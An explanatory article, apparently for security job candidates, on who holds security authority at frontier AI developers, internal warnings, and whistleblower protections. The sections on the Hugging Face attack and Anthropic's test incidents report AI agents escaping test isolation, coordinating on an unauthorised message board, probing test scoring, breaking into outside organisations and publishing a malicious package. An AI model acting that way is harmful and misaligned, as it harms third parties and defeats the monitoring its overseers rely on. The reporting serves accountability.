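The recruiter Kathy Lavinder's remark in The Straits Times that "security teams don't have a veto" was about executives' private lives, not training runs or releases. The best evidence of security staff's authority over those decisions is what developers publish and how they have behaved.

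### Does the reporting line matter?

At many companies the CISO reports to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the IT department. Critics argue that a CIO has to deliver systems on time and may therefore play down security findings. The equivalent at an AI developer is a CISO who reports to whoever is responsible for training or releasing models.

Research gives this argument some support. In *The influence of a good relationship between the internal audit and information security functions on information security outcomes* (2018), Steinbart, Raschke and colleagues found that CISOs who reported outside the IT department had better relationships with internal auditors. Organisations where that relationship was good detected more security incidents, both before and after they did serious harm, so the reporting line helps indirectly. This also suggests that a developer with better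 oversight may disclose more incidents than a careless one, which makes the number of disclosures a poor way to compare them.

*The Association between Top Management Involvement and Compensation and Information Security Breaches* (Kwon, Ulmer and Wang, 2013) found fewer reported breaches at companies with an IT executive in the top management team. But the study covered IT executives in general, and a well-run company may be more likely both to promote such people and to avoid breaches. Consultants often repeat figures from a PwC survey of about 2014, which found that companies whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents, and 46% higher losses, than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. These were companies' own estimates, and the survey couldn't show that the reporting line caused the difference.

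None of this research covered AI developers. The reporting line is worth asking about, but it probably shouldn't be the deciding factor in whether to accept a job. A CISO who reports to the chief executive but sees them twice a year may have less influence than one who reports to a chief technology officer who reads every serious finding.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

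OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its published procedure for handling models with dangerous abilities. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the decision. A Safety and Security Committee in the non-profit foundation that controls the company sits above them. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

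This is the strongest board-level power that any of the three companies has published, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which should help. The power Stokel-Walker describes covers safety procedures and releases, and it's unclear whether the committee could stop a training run over poorly protected weights.

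Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, so it would have to work through the directors it chooses.

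Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known for work in information security, so Anthropic's security chief presumably has to explain technical risks to them in plain language. Kevin Frazier, a law academic, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

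In the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the main decisions. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This gives staff who cite the policy to argue for a delay a weaker case. But Anthropic has also warned investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, which makes a delay easier to defend to shareholders.

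Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, refers to several internal councils that review and approve the response when a model nears a dangerous ability, but it doesn't name one person accountable for the decision. The framework also recommends security levels based on RAND's scale. Alphabet, Google's parent company, assigns oversight of cybersecurity to its board's audit and compliance committee, whose remit covers everything from Gmail to data centres.

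| Developer | Who decides under its framework | Check at board level | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designated alternative, after advice | Foundation committee can halt a release | Whether the committee can stop a training run |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in the 2025 policy | Safety and risk committee; trust picks most directors | Whether the committee can overrule management |
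| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Alphabet's audit and compliance committee | Who can refuse, and how much attention AI gets |

None of these documents seems to give the CISO the right to stop anything. Annual reports may eventually help, because US stock-market rules have since 2023 required listed companies to describe in them which managers handle cybersecurity and how the board hears about it. The rules don't require this in an IPO prospectus, so Anthropic's first annual report, probably due in early 2027, should be more useful to a candidate than its IPO filing. OpenAI's filing was confidential when the company announced it in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so candidates may want to check whether a public version has appeared.

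### What happened to warnings at OpenAI

Much more is publicly known about how OpenAI's leaders handled internal warnings than about how any other developer's leaders did. That may be partly because OpenAI's former staff talk to reporters.

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Three unnamed people described the memo to Reuters, in a November 2026 report that NDTV carried. Later in 2023, after an outsider had broken in and taken details of GPT-4, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but those channels apparently contained the GPT-4 details.

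OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had given him a formal warning for sharing the memo with the board, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. An OpenAI spokeswoman said in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. If Aschenbrenner's is, a researcher at OpenAI could reach the board but was not protected from being punished for it.

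Others at OpenAI complained too. Five unnamed people told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search through it.

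OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in 2024 and appointed Paul Nakasone, the former NSA director, to it that June. Dane Stuckey became CISO in October 2024. OpenAI said it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of Reuters' sources agreed. OpenAI spokeswoman Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in security as one of the world's most targeted organisations, and that its recent actions "show that program doing its job".

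The best-documented warning came in 2026, months before the attack on Hugging Face, when two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) is based partly on these messages, which its reporters saw, so this evidence is stronger than a source's memory. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The claim that OpenAI then added no new protections comes only from the two employees, whom the newspaper doesn't name.

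Employees also told The New York Times that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, wasn't closely involved. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them, but recognised "a need to move faster". Stuckey's formal reporting line doesn't seem to be public.

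Outsiders had trouble too. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported in September that an attacker on a compromised device could read a ChatGPT user's entire chat history. He said the report languished in the bug bounty programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly, and they all responded. When Hacktron's researchers reported their break-in, Stuckey called the lengths they had gone to "pretty sad", though he later apologised. A security chief under pressure may well resent uninvited testers, but a junior engineer who saw that message would probably hesitate to report an embarrassing flaw.

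### The attack on Hugging Face, and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. They were taking part in a test of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated afterwards and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

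Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. This closely fits the two employees' warning. Somebody watching the test properly would have had a good chance of noticing 70,000 unauthorised messages. But better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, since the isolation also failed. It is also unclear how many other warnings executives received that spring, or how many of those were wrong.

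After the attack, OpenAI did what the two employees had in effect asked for. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes new requirements for isolating workloads and networks, and continuous security testing. A new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI also stopped or delayed several pieces of work. The dates below come from Maundrill, The New York Times and OpenAI's own post *Path to Astra*.

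| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced a pause in internal work on its Astra model until the work met stricter controls |
| 18 August | Said it had paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| 28 August | Started that run |
| Late September | Paused training of its most advanced models after one broke through the new safeguards and reached the internet |
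| 28 September | Said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The New York Times attributes the last decision to security concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Staff objections can therefore affect a release at OpenAI, at least after a public disaster. A candidate needs to know whether objections would still matter when there has been no disaster and a rival is about to launch.

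Two unnamed people told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had also taken charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems. He ordered August's reassignment of engineers to security, which a CISO without his position might not have managed. The arrangement gives security more resources, but it may also create a conflict of interest because he has products to ship. Someone interviewing for OpenAI's security team should ask what happens when Sottiaux and Stuckey disagree.

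### Anthropic's own test incidents

Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one model, Mythos 5, had published a malicious Python package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The earliest break-in apparently went undetected for about three months, far longer than OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack, although that attack was more conspicuous.

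Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it stopped this work voluntarily after its models had broken into someone else's systems.

There seems to be no public account of Anthropic staff warning about these tests beforehand. Perhaps its leaders listen better, nobody foresaw the problem, or nobody told a reporter. Neither company has said publicly who decided on the pauses, so the pauses show that executives at both will accept delays, but not that a security chief can impose one.

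### How much delay is worth it

Executives who put speed first can reasonably argue that every security layer takes researchers' time, and that a developer that waits while its rivals carry on may lose its lead to companies that care less about safety. Reuters notes that an open research culture also helps developers attract staff. Security teams can become obstructive too. Reviewers whom nobody criticises for delays have an incentive to keep asking for more documents, and frustrated researchers then move their work to tools the security team can't see.

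Weak security also causes delays. Suppose a developer runs ten projects at once and an incident forces it to pause all of them for 14 days, a loss of 140 project-days. It runs 60 risky tests a year, and the security review before each test delays one project. The last column shows how much the reviews would have to reduce the yearly chance of an incident to save as much time as they take. All the inputs are invented.

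| Review policy | Project-days lost to reviews | Cut in the chance of an incident needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One day for the 15 riskiest tests | 15 | 11 percentage points |
| One day for all 60 tests | 60 | 43 percentage points |
| A week for all 60 tests | 420 | Impossible, since it would have to exceed 100 |

If only speed mattered, short reviews of the riskiest tests could easily be worthwhile, but slow reviews of everything never could be. This calculation leaves out harm to the organisation the agents attack and damage to trust. Reuters reports that the Hugging Face attack brought scrutiny from local, state and federal officials, including the White House. Including those harms would justify longer reviews.

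The example also shows why a good security chief should want limited authority. A chief who can delay a few dangerous tests for a day and lets the rest proceed without a meeting will probably keep that power longer than one who insists on approving everything.

### What a candidate should read and ask

Candidates should first check who the developer's safety framework names as making the final decision. They should then read the company's stock-market filings, if it has any, and its reports on past incidents. A useful incident report covers how long the problem lasted, who noticed it and which rule changed afterwards, while one that describes only how quickly the company responded is closer to publicity.

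Candidates should also ask for the confidentiality agreement and the standard exit agreement before signing anything. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms that could have cost former staff their vested shares for criticising the company. Anyone offered similar terms should ask a lawyer to look at them.

In interviews, questions about specific past events work better than questions about culture, because every company says it takes security seriously.

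| Question | Reassuring answer | Sign of weak authority |
|---|---|---|
| When did security last delay a test, training run or release? | A recent case, including who objected and how long it took | "We've never needed to", and nobody knows who could have |
| Who can overrule the security chief? | One named executive, in writing | "We talk until everyone agrees" |
| How many exceptions to the security rules are open, and when does the oldest end? | A number and a date | Nobody counts them |
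| When did the security chief last meet directors without other executives? | Last quarter | "The chief executive keeps the board informed" |
| How long did the last critical finding take to fix? | A number of days, and the reason for any delay | It's still waiting for another team |
| What happened to the last person who raised a serious concern? | They still work here, and someone can describe the fix | They left, and people describe them as difficult |

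Candidates should put the delay question to the hiring manager, a security engineer and a researcher separately. If the manager describes holding up a test for four days in March, but the researcher remembers it starting on time after somebody promised to add logging later, the candidate should ask whether anyone added the logging. A company may reasonably refuse to name the project, but it has little reason to hide whether such a delay has ever happened.

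An engineer with five years' experience can't expect private meetings with directors. The two best questions for them to ask are probably how long the last critical finding took to fix and whether their future manager has ever won an argument with a research lead.

A candidate for security chief has the most leverage between receiving the offer and signing it. The offer letter should include the reporting line, meetings with directors, the authority to put risky tests on hold, a minimum number of engineers and legal protection. In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, formerly Uber's security chief, of crimes connected with concealing a data breach, so a candidate should ask whether the company's insurance for directors and officers would cover the security chief, and whether they could hire their own lawyer in a crisis.

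A candidate who gets weak answers may still be right to accept the job. A developer that has just had a humiliating incident may be ready to give its security team more power, and someone who joins then could achieve more than at a company where everything already works. But before joining, the candidate should decide what would make them leave, such as a second critical finding still unfixed after 90 days.

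### When nobody acts on a warning

Someone whose warning gets no response usually has several options before going outside the company.

1. Write a one-page account of the problem, covering what could happen, who could cause it, the cheapest fix and the date by which someone should decide. "We don't monitor enough" is easy to put off. "Nobody would notice if these agents contacted each other" is harder.
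2. Send it to the manager and the security chief, and ask whoever declines the fix to accept the risk in writing.
3. Use the company's formal reporting channel, anonymously if necessary, and then approach the board committee responsible for safety or security.
4. Talk to an employment lawyer with whistleblowing experience before contacting anyone outside. The Signals Network, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, can help people find one.
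5. Report to a public authority that has power over the problem.

Security staff have to be especially careful with evidence, because they can open files that other employees can't. Copying logs to a personal computer can look like the thefts they are supposed to prevent, and may break the law. Writing a dated note of what they saw and where the company keeps the record is safer. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't protect people who give the same document to a journalist.

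Which other protections apply depends on where the person works and what they report.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
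| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in general | A suspected breach of almost any law or regulation | Public authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, now including Anthropic | Suspected fraud, or a breach of stock-market rules | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and job applicants in the EU | Breaches of the EU's AI Act, since August 2026 | The company's channel or an authority; the public only in limited cases |
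| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers in Britain, including at Google DeepMind in London | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety | The employer, a lawyer or an official regulator |

SB 53 fits this field best, but it has gaps. Contractors probably aren't covered. A catastrophic risk under the act involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a forgotten group of accounts that can read the weights probably doesn't qualify. But the act also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish, so an employee who reports that the company is breaking its own published rules may have protection even if there is no catastrophic risk. This is another reason to read the company's published framework before joining.

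SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. A candidate can ask how the channel works. If a hiring manager in California has never heard of it, the channel probably doesn't work well in practice.

Sarbanes-Oxley would cover someone at Anthropic who reported that the company had hidden a serious break-in from investors, but probably not someone who thought its passwords were weak. An employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint under the act, a deadline that is easy to miss while waiting for an internal investigation. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill for AI workers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but it doesn't seem to have passed.

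These laws help people win compensation or get their jobs back, usually after months or years. They don't make a manager fix the problem, and they don't stop other employers in a small field from hearing only one side of the story. Someone considering an outside report should get a lawyer's advice and, if possible, save a few months' expenses before sending it.
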